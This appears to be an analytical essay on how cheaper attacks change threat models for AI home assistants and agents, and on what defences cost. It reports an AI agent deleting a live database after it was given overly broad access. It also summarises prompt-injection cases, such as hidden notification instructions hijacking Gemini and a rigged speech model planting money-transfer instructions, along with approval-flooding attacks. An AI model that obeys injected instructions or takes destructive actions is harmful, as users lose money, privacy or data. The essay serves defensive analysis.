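The dog's-name password shows how quickly the gain can shrink. Suppose that 1% of customers use their dog's name as their password, and that a program can discover the dog's name for 1% of customers and the bank username for 1%. If these are independent, the attack works on one customer in a million. If 100 attackers try it, they all get into the same accounts and have to share the money, so the average attacker can expect only a hundred-millionth of an account's balance for each customer attacked.

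A system with a serious weakness can escape attack when attackers have an easier alternative. Researchers had found what Florêncio and Herley call an elegant attack on the PIN check for European bank cards, but thieves didn't need it because European shops also accepted American cards, which lacked that check.

Mosk observed a similar change of target among independent researchers who earn rewards for reporting flaws. After the large firms began searching their own code with a better model, a researcher who had worked only on that code reported 57% fewer flaws in it and about two and a half times as many in other companies' software. If criminals respond the same way, better security at large firms could lead some of them to attack smaller ones.

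Sceptics made a similar argument about covert audio early on. Six Colors, a technology site, pointed out that anyone close enough to give an Echo or Google Home an ultrasonic command would already have access to the house, so using it to open the front door was "kind of redundant". This objection worked against close-range ultrasound, but not against the later attacks from outside the house.

Visible value also helps explain why thieves took up relay attacks on cars but not covert audio attacks. According to *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, an attacker who spends effort on each victim needs value that is both visible and concentrated in a few targets. A thief can see an expensive car on a driveway, but can't tell from the pavement whether the smart speaker in the window can make payments.

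### When rarity stops being reassuring

This is a strong case for neglecting many possible attacks, but it describes attackers' choices under particular conditions. An attack may be rare because it will never be profitable, or because the targets have little worth taking, victims don't recognise it, or criminals still have easier methods.

Attacks on assistants may be hard to detect. Florêncio and Herley acknowledge that consumers who lose money have very little ability to find out how it happened. An owner who finds an unexplained command in an assistant's history is in much the same position.

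Attackers have easier methods available. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* cites Verizon figures in which attackers abused login credentials in 22% of breaches, exploited software flaws in 20% and used phishing in 16%. Mandiant found that exploiting flaws was the most common way in, at 33% of the cases it investigated. Most of that exploitation probably involved flaws that were already known. A criminal who can get in with a stolen password doesn't need a laser, but this could change if defenders made stolen passwords useless. Fake masts, for example, may have spread partly because operators had blocked links in ordinary texts.

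Greater capability in an assistant mainly changes what an attacker can gain. *Hackers could use poisoned WhatsApp and Slack notifications* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that attackers could take over Google's assistant, Gemini, by hiding instructions in phone notifications. *谷歌Gemini语音助理曝漏洞* (IT之家, 2026), a Chinese news report on the same finding, explains that a user's spoken "yes" to an apparently harmless question could authorise a different action. An attacker might control devices in the home or change the phone numbers in the user's contacts. The security company SafeBreach reported the problem to Google in August 2025, and Google reduced the risk that November.

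Another demonstration, described in *Say a few words, and a rigged AI asks for $5,000* (Zorz, 2026), used a tampered speech model that reacts to one person's voice and can alter the transcript to include instructions for AI agents to move money. The attack needed two minutes of genuine audio. The attacker would presumably also have to get the tampered model into a product that the victim uses, which may be much harder than finding the audio. Neither demonstration was a crime, but both attacks would be much more useful to an attacker than turning on airplane mode.

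A larger share of worthwhile targets would also make them easier to find. Herley's close-range attacker needs one success in 20. If one device in 100,000 is worthwhile, the attacker has to find a sign that is 5,000 times as common among worthwhile targets as among devices in general. If permission to make payments raised the share to one in 100, the sign would need to be only about five times as common. At one in 20, the attacker could choose victims at random. *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*, the journal version of Herley's paper, says that a tenfold fall in the density of profitable targets generally costs the attacker more than tenfold. A maker that turns on payments for every customer by default raises that density.

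Florêncio and Herley also found that a weak habit can be safe as long as few people share it, because attackers would gain too little from a rare weakness to justify trying it on everybody. Millions of identical assistants with the same settings don't have this protection. Fraud checks may still stop the payment, so a more capable assistant doesn't guarantee the thief a profit. But a lack of attacks so far is weak evidence that an assistant is safe if it could do much less until last year.

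### How much six cases can show

Attacks that spread are easier to find than those that fail, because they leave victims, court cases and crime statistics, while a failed attack may leave only a conference paper. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10 out of 100 cheap attacks eventually spread, and that a historian hears about nine of those 10 but only nine of the other 90. The historian would know of 18 attacks, half of which had spread, although the true share was one in ten. Poor records, such as the OECD entry that counts a laboratory demonstration as an incident, can exaggerate the danger further.

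The six cases are also not a random sample. Covert audio is the only one with no documented crime, and it is well known largely because researchers kept publishing striking demonstrations. There may be dozens of equally cheap attacks that criminals never used and that have since been forgotten.

We also can't use these cases to separate the two best explanations, a ready-made product and a route to money. Car relays, fake masts and cloned voices all had both, so we don't know whether either would have been enough alone. Four yes-or-no conditions can combine in 16 ways, and six cases can cover at most six of them.

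Three successes with no exceptions are little evidence for a rule. Even if the three cases were a random sample, they would be consistent with a rule that fails up to 63% of the time, at the 95% confidence level (1 − 0.05^(1/3)).

Six cases are more useful for rejecting sweeping claims than for making predictions. Covert audio is a counterexample to the claim that criminals soon take up any cheap attack, unless a good deal of crime has gone unnoticed. Car relays and fake masts are counterexamples to the claim that an attack needing someone nearby will stay rare. Makers can't use either result to estimate how likely the next cheap attack is to spread.

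To estimate that, researchers could take every attack presented at a security conference in one year and record what had happened to each a decade later. The studies of software flaws come closer to this than the six cases do, because they start from long lists of known flaws, including those that nobody exploited. They therefore provide stronger evidence that most weaknesses go unused, although a flaw in one program differs from a new way of attacking every assistant.

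## Rating attackers and harms again when costs fall

A maker cannot estimate from six cases how likely the next cheap attack is to spread, but it still has to decide which attacks belong in its threat model. Suppose a company sells a home assistant that can read its owner's messages, buy goods, make calls and unlock the front door. A few years ago, the company's threat model left out commands that people nearby cannot hear, because such attacks seemed too difficult. The company could check whether they are still that difficult by using attack potential, the points system evaluators use to rate an attack's difficulty. The points do not cover who would want to attack or how much harm would follow, so the company has to rate those separately.

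### How the points work

Common Criteria is an international scheme for evaluating the security of products. Its method is in the *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022), which is also the standard ISO/IEC 18045. Evaluators add up points for five factors, and a higher total means a harder attack.

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Time to find and carry out the attack | 0 for up to a day, 1 for a week, 2 for a fortnight, 4 for a month, 7 for two months, 10 for three, 13 for four, 15 for five, 17 for six, 19 for anything longer |
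| Expertise | Layperson 0; proficient 3; expert 6; experts in several fields 8 |
| Inside knowledge of the product | Public 0; restricted 3; sensitive 7; critical 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited or unnecessary 0; easy 1; moderate 4; difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0; specialised 4; bespoke 7; several bespoke types 9 |

Standard equipment is readily available to an attacker, for instance as a download. Specialised equipment takes some effort to acquire, but not undue effort. Bespoke equipment may need to be specially made or may be very expensive. The window of opportunity depends on how long the attacker needs access to the product and how many samples the attack uses up. "Easy" means less than a day and fewer than ten samples, while "difficult" means at least a month or at least 100 samples.

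Carmakers use a closely related method from the vehicle standard ISO/SAE 21434. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (Breier and Hou, 2026) reproduces the standard's example values, which match those of Common Criteria except that the scale for time has only five steps. However, "High" in Common Criteria refers to the capability an attacker needs and means a hard attack, whereas "high" in the vehicle standard refers to the attack's feasibility and means an easy one.

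| Total | Attack potential needed (Common Criteria) | Feasibility (ISO/SAE 21434) |
|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | Basic | High |
| 10–13 | Enhanced-Basic | High |
| 14–19 | Moderate | Medium |
| 20–24 | High | Low |
| 25 or more | Beyond High | Very low |

Motivation adds no points to the total. Common Criteria treats it as part of attack potential in principle, but explains that a target's value is subjective and that it is hard to derive a probability of attack from motivation except at the extremes. A highly motivated attacker is also likely to acquire the necessary skill and equipment. A low total therefore means that many people could carry out the attack, but it doesn't show whether any of them will.

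### What brings a score down

If the equipment for an attack goes from specialised to standard, the attack's total falls by four points. If a layperson can do what used to take an expert, the total falls by six. Together, these changes would move an attack from 20 points, at the bottom of the "High" band, to 10, which is "Enhanced-Basic".

The scoring table has no row for price, so a fall in price affects the score only when it helps make the equipment readily available. The electronics for the laser attack became much cheaper between 2019 and 2024, but an evaluator would probably have called them specialised in both years, so the score would not have changed. Breier and Hou likewise rate tools for disturbing a chip's power supply as specialised, even though some cost only tens of dollars.

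Expertise and equipment usually go together, because an unskilled attacker makes poor use of good tools. Common Criteria mentions an exception for freely distributed tools that need little expertise. These tools commoditise an attack, which can lower the ratings in several rows of the table at once.

Publication can lower a score even more. Breier and Hou compare the first person to attack a car component with a follower who has the published procedure and the same equipment. In one of their examples, the attacker uses an electromagnetic pulse to defeat a check on the component's software. The first attacker needs an expert and up to six months, so the attack scores 27 points, which is rated "very low" feasibility. A follower needs only a week, which lowers the score to 11 and raises the feasibility to "high". A follower who had to take the part out of a stranger's car and put it back unnoticed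 would score 21, or "low".

Breier and Hou recommend rating an attack for the follower unless evidence shows that attackers have to study each unit afresh. They point out that vehicles can stay in service for well over a decade, which gives followers plenty of time. The same reasoning applies to an assistant that controls a door lock.

Smartcard evaluators score the work of creating an attack separately from the work of repeating it on another card, which is close to the distinction between fixed and marginal cost. *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), guidance from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, adds two points for several days' work creating the attack, but four if every repetition requires that much work. When a new technique can be used on other products, the effort of inventing it stops counting after a date that the certification body sets.

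The guidance assumes that the first attacker passes on complete instructions. According to a footnote, this is a worst case, since rival criminal organisations may not want to share. The assumption is fair for most covert audio attacks, because researchers have published their methods.

Scores from the two scales are not comparable. According to GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry body for secure chips, a total of 20 is "Basic" on the smartcard scale but "High" on the general one.

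### Scoring a command that nobody hears

The company could score three ways a stranger might attack the home assistant with covert audio: inventing the ultrasonic attack of 2017, copying it once the research was public, and copying the 2023 version that plays through the victim's own speaker. An asterisk marks a judgement.

| Factor | Inventing it, 2017 | Copying it | Copying the 2023 version |
|---|---|---|---|
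| Time | Three months: 10* | One week: 1* | One week: 1* |
| Expertise | Expert: 6* | Proficient: 3* | Proficient: 3* |
| Inside knowledge | Public: 0* | Public: 0* | Public: 0* |
| Window of opportunity | Moderate: 4* | Moderate: 4* | Easy: 1* |
| Equipment | Specialised: 4 | Specialised: 4* | Standard: 0 |
| **Total** | **24 (High)** | **12 (Enhanced-Basic)** | **5 (Basic)** |

Only two of the 15 ratings follow fairly directly from published facts: specialised bench equipment in 2017 and no special equipment in 2023. The cheap portable kit from 2017 is harder to classify, but "specialised" seems more accurate than "standard" because somebody had to assemble it.

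The window of opportunity is the hardest row to rate. A hidden command takes seconds and uses up no samples, so the published definition would make the window "easy" in all three cases. That ignores how close a stranger in 2017 had to get to the device. Breier and Hou cite industry critics who found that analysts understand this factor very differently, and others who found that it fails to separate remote attacks from physical ones. Breier and Hou's own method rates the window by who the attacker is. Access to a car is unlimited for its owner, moderate for a workshop and difficult for an unauthorised stranger. The table follows that approach, with "moderate" for a stranger who could visit the house or stand near the owner in a café.

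On these ratings, publication lowered the total by 12 points, and the move to the victim's own speaker lowered it by another 7. If someone sold a ready-made tool that a layperson could use in a day, the total would be 1, but no such product is known.

The score had already halved by the end of 2017, so the company can no longer exclude the attack as too difficult. Nobody has documented a crime using the attack in the nine years since, and the company might still exclude it because attackers gain too little. But that reason depends on what the assistant is allowed to do, and the score is the same whether the hidden command plays a song or opens the front door.

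### Who could do it, and who would want to

The points describe what an attack requires. In a 2024 study of how to protect AI models from theft, the American research organisation RAND defined five levels of "operational capacity" to describe what an attacker has. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) uses the same levels for the theft of research ideas.

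| Level | Roughly comparable to | Budget for the operation |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, for several days | Up to $1,000 |
| OC2 | One broadly capable person, for several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, for several months, or an insider | Up to $1 million |
| OC4 | 100 people with varied skills, for a year | Up to $10 million |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of the public state of the art, for years | Up to $1 billion |

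The levels rate operations rather than the people who run them. An experienced hacker's attacks on random targets count as OC1, because no single target gets much effort. Inventing the covert attack, with an expert working for three months, would probably have been OC3. Copying it takes about a week and little money, which makes it OC1 or OC2.

The next table applies this to the home assistant. RAND did not rate these actors' use of assistants, so the levels and harms are judgements.

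| Actor | Motive | Access | Level | Likely harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prankster | Amusement or attention | Remote, or as a visitor | OC1 | Unwanted calls and orders, usually minor |
| Abusive partner or stalker | Control, fear or revenge | May live there, have lived there or own the account | OC1 money with an insider's access | Surveillance, threats or violence against one person |
| Burglar | Goods to sell | Outside the house | OC1 | Theft from one home, possibly a confrontation |
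| Fraud group | Money | Remote | OC2 or OC3 | Purchases and misuse of messages in many homes |
| Competitor | Trade secrets, or damage to the maker | Remote, with test units from a shop | OC2 or OC3 | Stolen business messages, lost customers |
| State | Intelligence or repression | Remote or physical, as needed | OC4 or OC5 | Surveillance of selected people, possibly many |

Pranksters are probably the most sensitive to price and effort, because they have little to gain. A free tool that worked in a day could attract people who would never spend $380 on a laser kit. Most of their pranks would be trivial, but they could also make an assistant that places calls ring the emergency services.

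Burglars can reach the door, but they have an easier method than an inaudible command. Breier and Hou define one attack as dominating another if it can cause at least the same harm and requires no more on any of the five factors. Shouting through the letterbox of an empty house dominates an inaudible command, because it needs no equipment or skill. If the company blocks shouted commands, it has to rate the inaudible one again, since that may now be the easiest way in. Shouting also doesn't dominate when people are at home, because they would hear it.

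Fraud groups have the opposite problem. They can afford the equipment at any of the published prices, but they need many victims. The covert attack was therefore of little use to them until 2023, when it no longer required anyone to be nearby. They would want permission to buy goods and read messages, and would have little use for control of the door.

There is less evidence about competitors. RAND places industrial espionage groups in OC3, and a rival could buy the same assistant and study it for as long as it liked. But most households have no trade secrets, so this threat matters mainly if people use the product at work. A rival could also try to embarrass the maker by issuing a large number of harmless but annoying commands.

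An attack's price is a poor guide to whether a state will use it. RAND points out that states develop attack methods once and use them many times, so each additional operation costs far less than developing the method did. A state might use a $500,000 attack against a journalist, for example, because it may have already spent the money. A state could probably have attacked this assistant from the day it went on sale, so cheaper equipment hardly affects its ability to do so.

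### When the attacker lives in the house

The scores for the covert command apply to an attacker who is a stranger. A partner who lives in the house can just talk to the assistant, so the score is zero on every row, and would have been in 2017. Cheaper equipment has made no difference to this attacker, but each new permission has, because it adds to what anyone in the house can ask for.

*Are Smart Home Devices Abandoning IPV Victims?* (Alshehri and Ben Salem, 2020) reviews research on intimate partner violence through smart home devices. It finds that these devices can give their owner "ultimate power" over a partner in the same household, and that smart homes make abuse more effective and less risky for the abuser. The finding concerns what the technology makes possible, not how many people are victims. It fits the example because an abuser can use the assistant to read a partner's messages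 without taking her phone, or to unlock the door without breaking it.

An attacker's budget is a poor guide to the risk a household faces. A fraud group with a million dollars leaves a household alone if the expected profit is too small, but an abusive partner may carry on for years without spending or earning anything. The partner also has regular access to one particular person, which the fraud group finds hardest to obtain. A company that reads only the budgets in RAND's levels can miss this, because it would put an abusive partner in OC1 with the hobbyists. RAND itself puts insiders in OC3 despite their modest resources because they have so much access, and a partner has an insider's access to the household.

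Even so, the comparison with OC3 is imperfect. RAND groups insiders with crime syndicates because a robust defence against either requires a similar investment. But a household's defences against a crime syndicate may not protect anyone from an abusive partner. For example, a check that recognises the owner's voice does not stop an abuser who is the owner.

A threat model that defines an attacker as anyone other than the authorised user excludes attacks by that user. Breier and Hou warn of a similar gap in the vehicle standard. It rates harm to road users, so an owner who tampers with his own car may seem out of scope, even though disabling a speed limiter endangers other road users. Similarly, the account holder of a home assistant may use it to harm someone who has no account.

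The vehicle standard's two simpler rating methods would make this worse. Breier and Hou show that both give every attack requiring physical access a "very low" feasibility, whatever the product. An abuser's attack would get that rating if he had to pick up the speaker to change its settings, although he could do so any evening.

Moving out should end a former partner's unlimited access, and an attack from outside would then need a new score. But the access may often continue because the old account still works. Experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues judged that even OC1 attackers could exploit exposed passwords, faulty settings and the access of former employees, mainly because of defenders' mistakes. A former partner whose login nobody has removed is much like a former employee. If the household does remove the login, cheaper covert attacks become relevant again, since they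 might restore a stalker's access. The price of the equipment matters to him because he would be buying it to use against only one victim.

### Many small losses or one severe harm

The vehicle standard rates harm in four categories (safety, financial, operational and privacy), each from negligible to severe, and then combines the harm rating with feasibility. In its example table, an attack with major consequences has a risk value of 1 out of 5 if its feasibility is very low and 4 if it is high. The same categories could apply to the home assistant. Unlocking the door mainly affects safety, buying goods affects finances, and reading messages affects privacy. Calls could fall into almost any category, depending on whom the assistant rings.

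These ratings do not show how many people an attack would harm. In an invented example, the assistant has a million users, and a fraud group uses it to place an unwanted $50 order for 1% of them. The total loss is $500,000, or 50 cents per user, and the shops might refund much of it. A stalker also uses the assistant to enter one woman's home. Almost any figure for that harm would be tiny when averaged over a million users. A company would deal with the fraud first if it ranked threats by total loss, but with the stalker first if it ranked them by the worst outcome for any one person.

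Adding up all harms in dollars doesn't settle how to rate them. Murray and colleagues measured only economic harm in their models of cybercrime, for simplicity, and acknowledged that attacks can also cause psychological and physical harm. Dollars are reasonable for comparing kinds of ransomware, but they would leave out most of the harm an abusive partner does. It is safer to keep two lists, one for losses that grow with the number of victims and one for severe harm to a single person, and to set a limit for each.

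Breier and Hou make a similar distinction when they decide how much evidence a carmaker needs before it can rely on a component's resistance. They require test results if an attack has severe consequences and would spread to other vehicles, for instance because the vehicles share a secret key. If the severe consequences stay with the attacked vehicle, a summary of an evaluation is normally enough, because the attacker must have had physical access to that vehicle. The need for physical access is much less reassuring in a home, where the most dangerous attacker may have it every day. Breier and Hou allow organisations that disagree to apply the stricter rule, and the maker of an assistant that opens doors has good reason to do so.

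Some threats belong on both lists. If one user in 10,000 were abused by a partner through the assistant, 100 people in a million would be severely harmed, even without a shared flaw or an organised group. A permission to read messages could expose one person to severe harm and give a fraud group thousands of people's bank codes.

### False precision and a way round it

A total of 12 is a sum of opinions, not a measurement. Common Criteria warns that its values are "not mathematically proven" and may need adjusting for different technologies. Its own worked example doesn't match its tables. In the example, a layperson with standard equipment and "easy" access guesses a four-digit code in about 42 hours, for a total of 1. According to the table, the time and the easy access should each add a point, for a total of 2. The text also places the result below "Basic", although the table of bands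 starts "Basic" at zero.

Differences of a point or so between the two standards may not matter, but some are large enough to change an attack's rating. Suppose an expert with specialised equipment, unlimited access and public information needs six weeks for an attack. Common Criteria gives seven points for the time and 17 in total, which is "Moderate". The vehicle standard has no step between one month and six months, so the time alone adds 17 points. The total is then 27, and the same attack's feasibility is "very low", two bands harder.

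Röttgermann, Blossey and Schülting (2025), in *A pragmatic Approach to apply HEAVENS Threat-Level for Attack Feasibility Determination*, concede that experts will choose different ratings and that a counting system cannot remove this uncertainty. They compared the vehicle standard's points with a simpler system that ignores time. Across all 256 combinations of the other four factors, the two systems gave the same feasibility level in 189 (74%) and never differed by more than one level. This agreement offers limited reassurance, because both systems used the same four ratings, and the missing time score was calculated from them. If an analyst misjudged the expertise an attack requires, the mistake would affect both results. The time scores the paper reproduces for the standard also differ from those in Breier and Hou, who list 17 points for six months where this paper lists four.

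The usual reply is that a visible guess is better than a hidden one. Murray and colleagues argue that publishing numbers lets experts find exactly where they disagree, which they can't do with words alone. RAND similarly argues that readers who know the assumptions behind its levels can adjust them. Two engineers who disagree about whether an attack is "unrealistic" may have nothing further to discuss, but if one rated the window of opportunity 4 and the other 10, they know they disagree about how easily a stranger can get near the speaker.

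This reply is convincing only if people show their uncertainty as well as their totals. For inventing the covert attack in 2017, the time could reasonably be anything from one to six months, the expertise 6 or 8, and the window anything from "easy" to "difficult", which puts the total between 15 and 39. Copying that attack could score from 4 to 24 if the follower needed anything from a day to a month and the equipment might count as standard. The 2023 version could score from 3 to 14. The last two ranges overlap so much that the difference between their totals, 12 and 5, proves little.

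Comparing the rows works better. In the home-assistant table, copying the 2023 version takes no more time, expertise or inside knowledge than copying the earlier one, and it needs less access and simpler equipment. If those judgements are right, the 2023 version is easier to copy however many points anyone assigns to each level. Breier and Hou's test for dominance relies on this kind of comparison for the same reason. The comparison doesn't show how much easier the attack has become, but a company may not need to know that to decide whether to look at it again.

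Breier and Hou would reopen a decision when the product's design or the attackers it has to consider change, when a new secret or security check is added, or when someone publishes an attack on a similar component. For the home assistant, the publication of the 2023 attack would have been enough. Giving the assistant permission to unlock the door would also have been enough, although that changed none of the points.

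## What defences cost and who pays for them

A maker that puts a cheap attack back into its threat model has to choose a defence and find someone to pay for it. Like an attack, a defence has a fixed cost to develop and a marginal cost for each device or use. With each use, users also lose time and convenience, which the maker's accounts don't show.

| Defence | Who pays | Can devices already sold receive it? | What users lose |
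|---|---|---|---|
| Better microphones and other hardware | The maker, then buyers through the price | Only as an add-on | Little, unless the add-on is bulky |
| Detection software | The maker | Usually, while the maker still updates them | Genuine requests that it blocks |
| User confirmation | Users, in time | Yes | Speed and, eventually, attention |
| Separating untrusted content from actions | The developer | Often, through the maker's servers | Tasks that need both |
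| Monitoring and fast response | The maker, for as long as people use the product | Yes, if they connect to the maker's servers | Some privacy |

### Protecting the microphone

*SUAD* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a defence against ultrasonic commands in which a phone's own speaker constantly plays a signal too high for people to hear. The signal disrupts the hidden commands but not ordinary speech. On six phones, it blocked more than 98% of attempts with each of three attacks, from 50 cm away and with normal background noise, and the phones still responded to their users.

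A manufacturer could presumably add this defence to phones it has already sold, since they have the speaker. But the speaker has to keep playing, and the tests covered only ultrasound, not lasers or altered recordings. If each attempt had an independent 2% chance of getting through, an attacker who tried 50 times would also have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once.

*METAGUARDIAN* (Ning, Wang and Tang, 2025) puts a 3D-printed resin cover over the microphone. The cover's internal channels weaken ultrasound and distort altered recordings before they reach the device, and it needs no power or software. The researchers tested it on five phones and four smart speakers in a quiet laboratory. It stopped every attempt at the distances from which three inaudible attacks usually work, and more than 93% at half a metre. It also blocked all the light from a laser pointer. The devices still recognised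 every ordinary command from 20 volunteers. Each success rate comes from only 30 attempts, so even a perfect score is consistent with about one attack in ten getting through.

Owners can download and print the design, so they can protect old devices without the maker's help. They may not want the covers, which Ning and colleagues concede are often bulky, heavy and unattractive, and may interfere with features that use ultrasound, such as gesture recognition. On a smart speaker, each cover protects one microphone, so a speaker with six would need six covers. The owner also has to have heard of the attack, as with shielded pouches for car keys.

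Owners can't easily install third-party detection software instead. Smart speakers from Amazon, Apple, Xiaomi and Huawei don't give outside software access to their audio. Microphones also differ so much that a detector developed on one device may fail on another. Ning and colleagues recorded the same command on several devices and found that one of the three features an existing detector relies on varied by 81%. On some phones, the detector classified an attack as genuine. Some detectors respond to an attack by switching off the microphone, which also stops the owner from using the assistant.

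### The price of a false alarm

The rarer attacks are, the more false alarms a detector raises for each one it catches. If d is the detection rate, f the false-alarm rate and r the share of requests that are attacks, then

false alarms per attack caught = f(1 − r) / (d·r)

If one request in a million were an attack, the self-check that Chen and colleagues tried (28% detection, 4% false alarms) would raise about 143,000 false alarms for each attack it caught. In a household that made 20 requests a day, it would raise a false alarm on most days and catch an attack about once in 490 years. If each alarm took five seconds to dismiss, users would together spend about 200 hours for every attack caught. At $10 an hour, that is $2,000, which is too much to prevent an unwanted $50 order but perhaps not to prevent a burglary.

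Even a detector that caught every attack would raise 40,000 false alarms for each one if it had the same 4% false-alarm rate. Chen and colleagues' best detector monitored the model's attention. If half the clips in its test were attacks, its results imply about 20,000 false alarms per attack caught, or about 111,000 once the attacker had adapted to it.

Liu and colleagues (the team whose volunteers listened for hidden commands, not the SUAD team) built a detector that caught more than 80% of several types of attack. It raised more false alarms where there was a lot of speech, which is a drawback in a living room with a television.

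Checking fewer requests helps more. If only one request in 100 could do serious harm, and attackers were interested only in those, a maker could run the self-check on them alone. Attacks would then make up one in 10,000 of the requests it checked, and the 143,000 false alarms would fall to about 1,400.

### Asking the user

A confirmation request costs the maker very little and works on old devices. Wang, Li and Tian examined 21 AI agent products in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (2026) and found that 15 asked users to approve actions. They argue that people have to stay involved because only users know what they want. But they also point out that one coding task can produce dozens of requests, and they call the users who have to answer them "OK-button machines."

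People soon stop reading repeated messages. *Harnessing the Challenges and Solutions to Improve Security Warnings*, a research review, describes an experiment in which the time people spent on a message fell from about 15 seconds to two after three exposures.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission requests. An attentive user would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything were safe, so the figure doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic's test with dangerous commands is more informative. According to an account of the test by Hyrax, a software vendor, people caught 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while an automated reviewer caught 937 (89%). People caught about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

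Anthropic had a stake in the result because it was making the automated reviewer the default. The 89% figure also does not measure how many harmless commands the reviewer blocked. Still, the difference is large. Hyrax also reports that users rejected 39% of the agent's proposed plans, against 3% of its individual requests. Perhaps people read a request carefully when it is rare and describes something they care about, although they may also reject a plan for reasons unrelated to safety.

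Frequent requests also lead people to turn them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of 290 user reports about agents and files, found that failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the agent's actions had gone through automatically, for instance because the user had chosen to allow everything. In 31, the request showed a command without explaining what it would do to the user's files. (Some reports involved both.)

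Asking users for approval less often is only a partial defence. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) simulated users who grow more likely to approve with each request. When the agent asked only about amounts and new payees, attacks succeeded in 31% of sessions, and 25 of those 31 percentage points came from actions that no longer needed approval. The rate at which the simulated users tired was an assumption, so the percentages may not hold for real users. Even so, removing requests helps only if the remaining ones cover the actions that attackers want. The study also tested flooding the simulated user with requests, which always succeeded when the number of requests was unlimited and succeeded about half the time when it was limited.

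Some warnings keep their effect. *The Impact of Multidimensional Warning Messages on Payment Security Behavior* found that people took longer over mobile payments when they saw a warning, particularly at medium risk. The extra time gives people a chance to notice a fraud, but doesn't guarantee that they will.

### Keeping what an assistant reads away from what it does

A developer can also prevent a stranger's text from triggering an action, for instance by blocking the part of the assistant that reads email from making payments. This protects people who never read warnings, and the developer can build it once for everybody. But an assistant that completely separates reading email from making payments can't carry out "pay the invoice in this email", which is the sort of task people want it for.

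The separation also needs upkeep. Sandboxing confines an agent to an isolated environment. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes it as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure it for each new capability. The boundaries tend to widen as users click "always allow", and Wang, Li and Tian found no product with a principled way of narrowing them again. They cite a July 2025 incident in which an agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database after an overly broad configuration had given it access.

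None of the 21 products lets users label which data sources they trust, and Wang, Li and Tian think such labelling doesn't match how people think about their data. Many products let users write rules in ordinary language. The researchers consider this "no better than asking the agent to promise to behave", because the model that has to obey the rules is the same one that an injection may have misled.

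### When an attack is too cheap to deter

Monitoring and fast response are for attacks that get past all other defences. Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, work out how much to spend on them. As in any Stackelberg model, one side commits first and the other responds. The defender starts by paying for testing, which finds weaknesses before attackers do, and for repair, which ends a break-in sooner. The attacker sees this spending and decides how hard to search for weaknesses.

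Let m be the rate at which the defender finds a weakness and μ the rate at which it repairs one after a break-in. The attacker makes an effort a, and each unit of effort adds r to the rate at which the attacker finds the weakness. The attacker gets there first with probability ra/(ra + m), and a break-in lasts 1/μ on average. If access is worth v per unit of time and each unit of effort costs c, the attacker's expected profit is

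(v/μ) × ra/(ra + m) − c·a

The attacker does best to give up once m × μ, the product of testing and repair, reaches vr/c, where c is the attacker's cost. If that cost halves, the defender needs to double m × μ to deter the attack. Below the threshold, the attacker keeps trying and breaks in with probability 1 − √(m·μ·c / vr).

In the main example, v is 4, r is 1, and both m and μ start at 1. The defender loses 8 per unit of time during a break-in and pays 0.6 for each extra unit of testing and 1.2 for each extra unit of repair. The table compares the defender's best choices when attacks are very cheap, at c = 0.125. Majumdar and Chavan give the totals, and the rows they don't report follow from their formulas.

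| | Repair speed fixed | Repair speed chosen freely |
|---|---|---|
| Testing rate, m | 1.39 | 1 |
| Repair rate, μ | 1 | 2.40 |
| Chance of a break-in | 79% | 73% |
| Expected time under attack | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| Extra spending on defence | 0.23 | 1.68 |
| Expected loss | 6.33 | 2.42 |
| **Total cost to the defender** | **6.57** | **4.10** |

A defender who can choose between testing and repair spends nothing extra on testing, even though testing costs half as much per unit. The attacker will probably find a weakness anyway, and a little more testing barely changes the odds of that, while faster repair shortens every break-in. Deterring the attacker completely would cost at least 7.8, more than either total. If attacks became more expensive, deterrence would become the better choice at c = 0.6, where it would cost 2.58. From c = 4, the defender's existing protection would be enough.

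The numbers are illustrative, and real attackers seldom know exactly what a defender has spent. A more serious limitation for an assistant is that harm in the model grows with the length of the break-in. This fits a thief who reads someone's messages for weeks, but a burglar needs the door unlocked for only a few seconds. Fast repair then protects the next household but not the first. Similarly, a fast response to a fraudulent payment helps the victim only if someone can still cancel the payment.

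### Shared warnings and wasted effort

Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, models attackers who use AI both to strengthen their attacks and to find ways round whatever defence they meet. The chance of a breach is

q₀h / [q₀h + (1 − q₀)(1 + δ·d·s)]

where q₀ is the chance before either side uses AI and h is how much AI strengthens the attack. On the defender's side, d is the investment in AI, s is the breadth of information it can use, and δ is its effectiveness. The adversarial discount is the share of δ that is lost as the attacker adapts.

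With invented values of q₀ = 0.2, h = 1, δ = 1 and d × s = 4, the chance of a breach is 4.8%. If the attacker's AI doubles h, the chance rises to 9.1%. If it also halves δ, the chance rises to 14.3%. Attackers can erode a defender's AI only if the defender has some, so part of the return on each new investment disappears as attackers respond to it.

Bono's main result concerns the number of places an attacker can try, which for an assistant might include email, web pages, notifications and the microphone. A defender who watches each place separately has to divide limited attention among them. In Bono's worst case, going from one place to ten makes the attacker's investment ten times as effective relative to the defender's. If everything the defender learns in one place also helps in the other nine, this disadvantage disappears. If only 10% of it helps, the attacker's advantage is still about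 5.3 times as large as with one place.

The model assumes that all the places are alike and leaves out the cost of sharing information between them. Sharing may be expensive in practice, particularly between companies that compete or have promised customers privacy.

Another approach is to waste the attacker's time. *Make the Adversary Spend More* (Cantelli-Forti, Marasco and colleagues, 2026) proposes judging decoy computers by a "Deception Exchange Rate", the effort attackers waste divided by the resources the defender uses. The paper's decoy uses a language model to answer an intruder's commands. Handling routine commands with ordinary software cut the amount of text the model had to process by about 63% per session.

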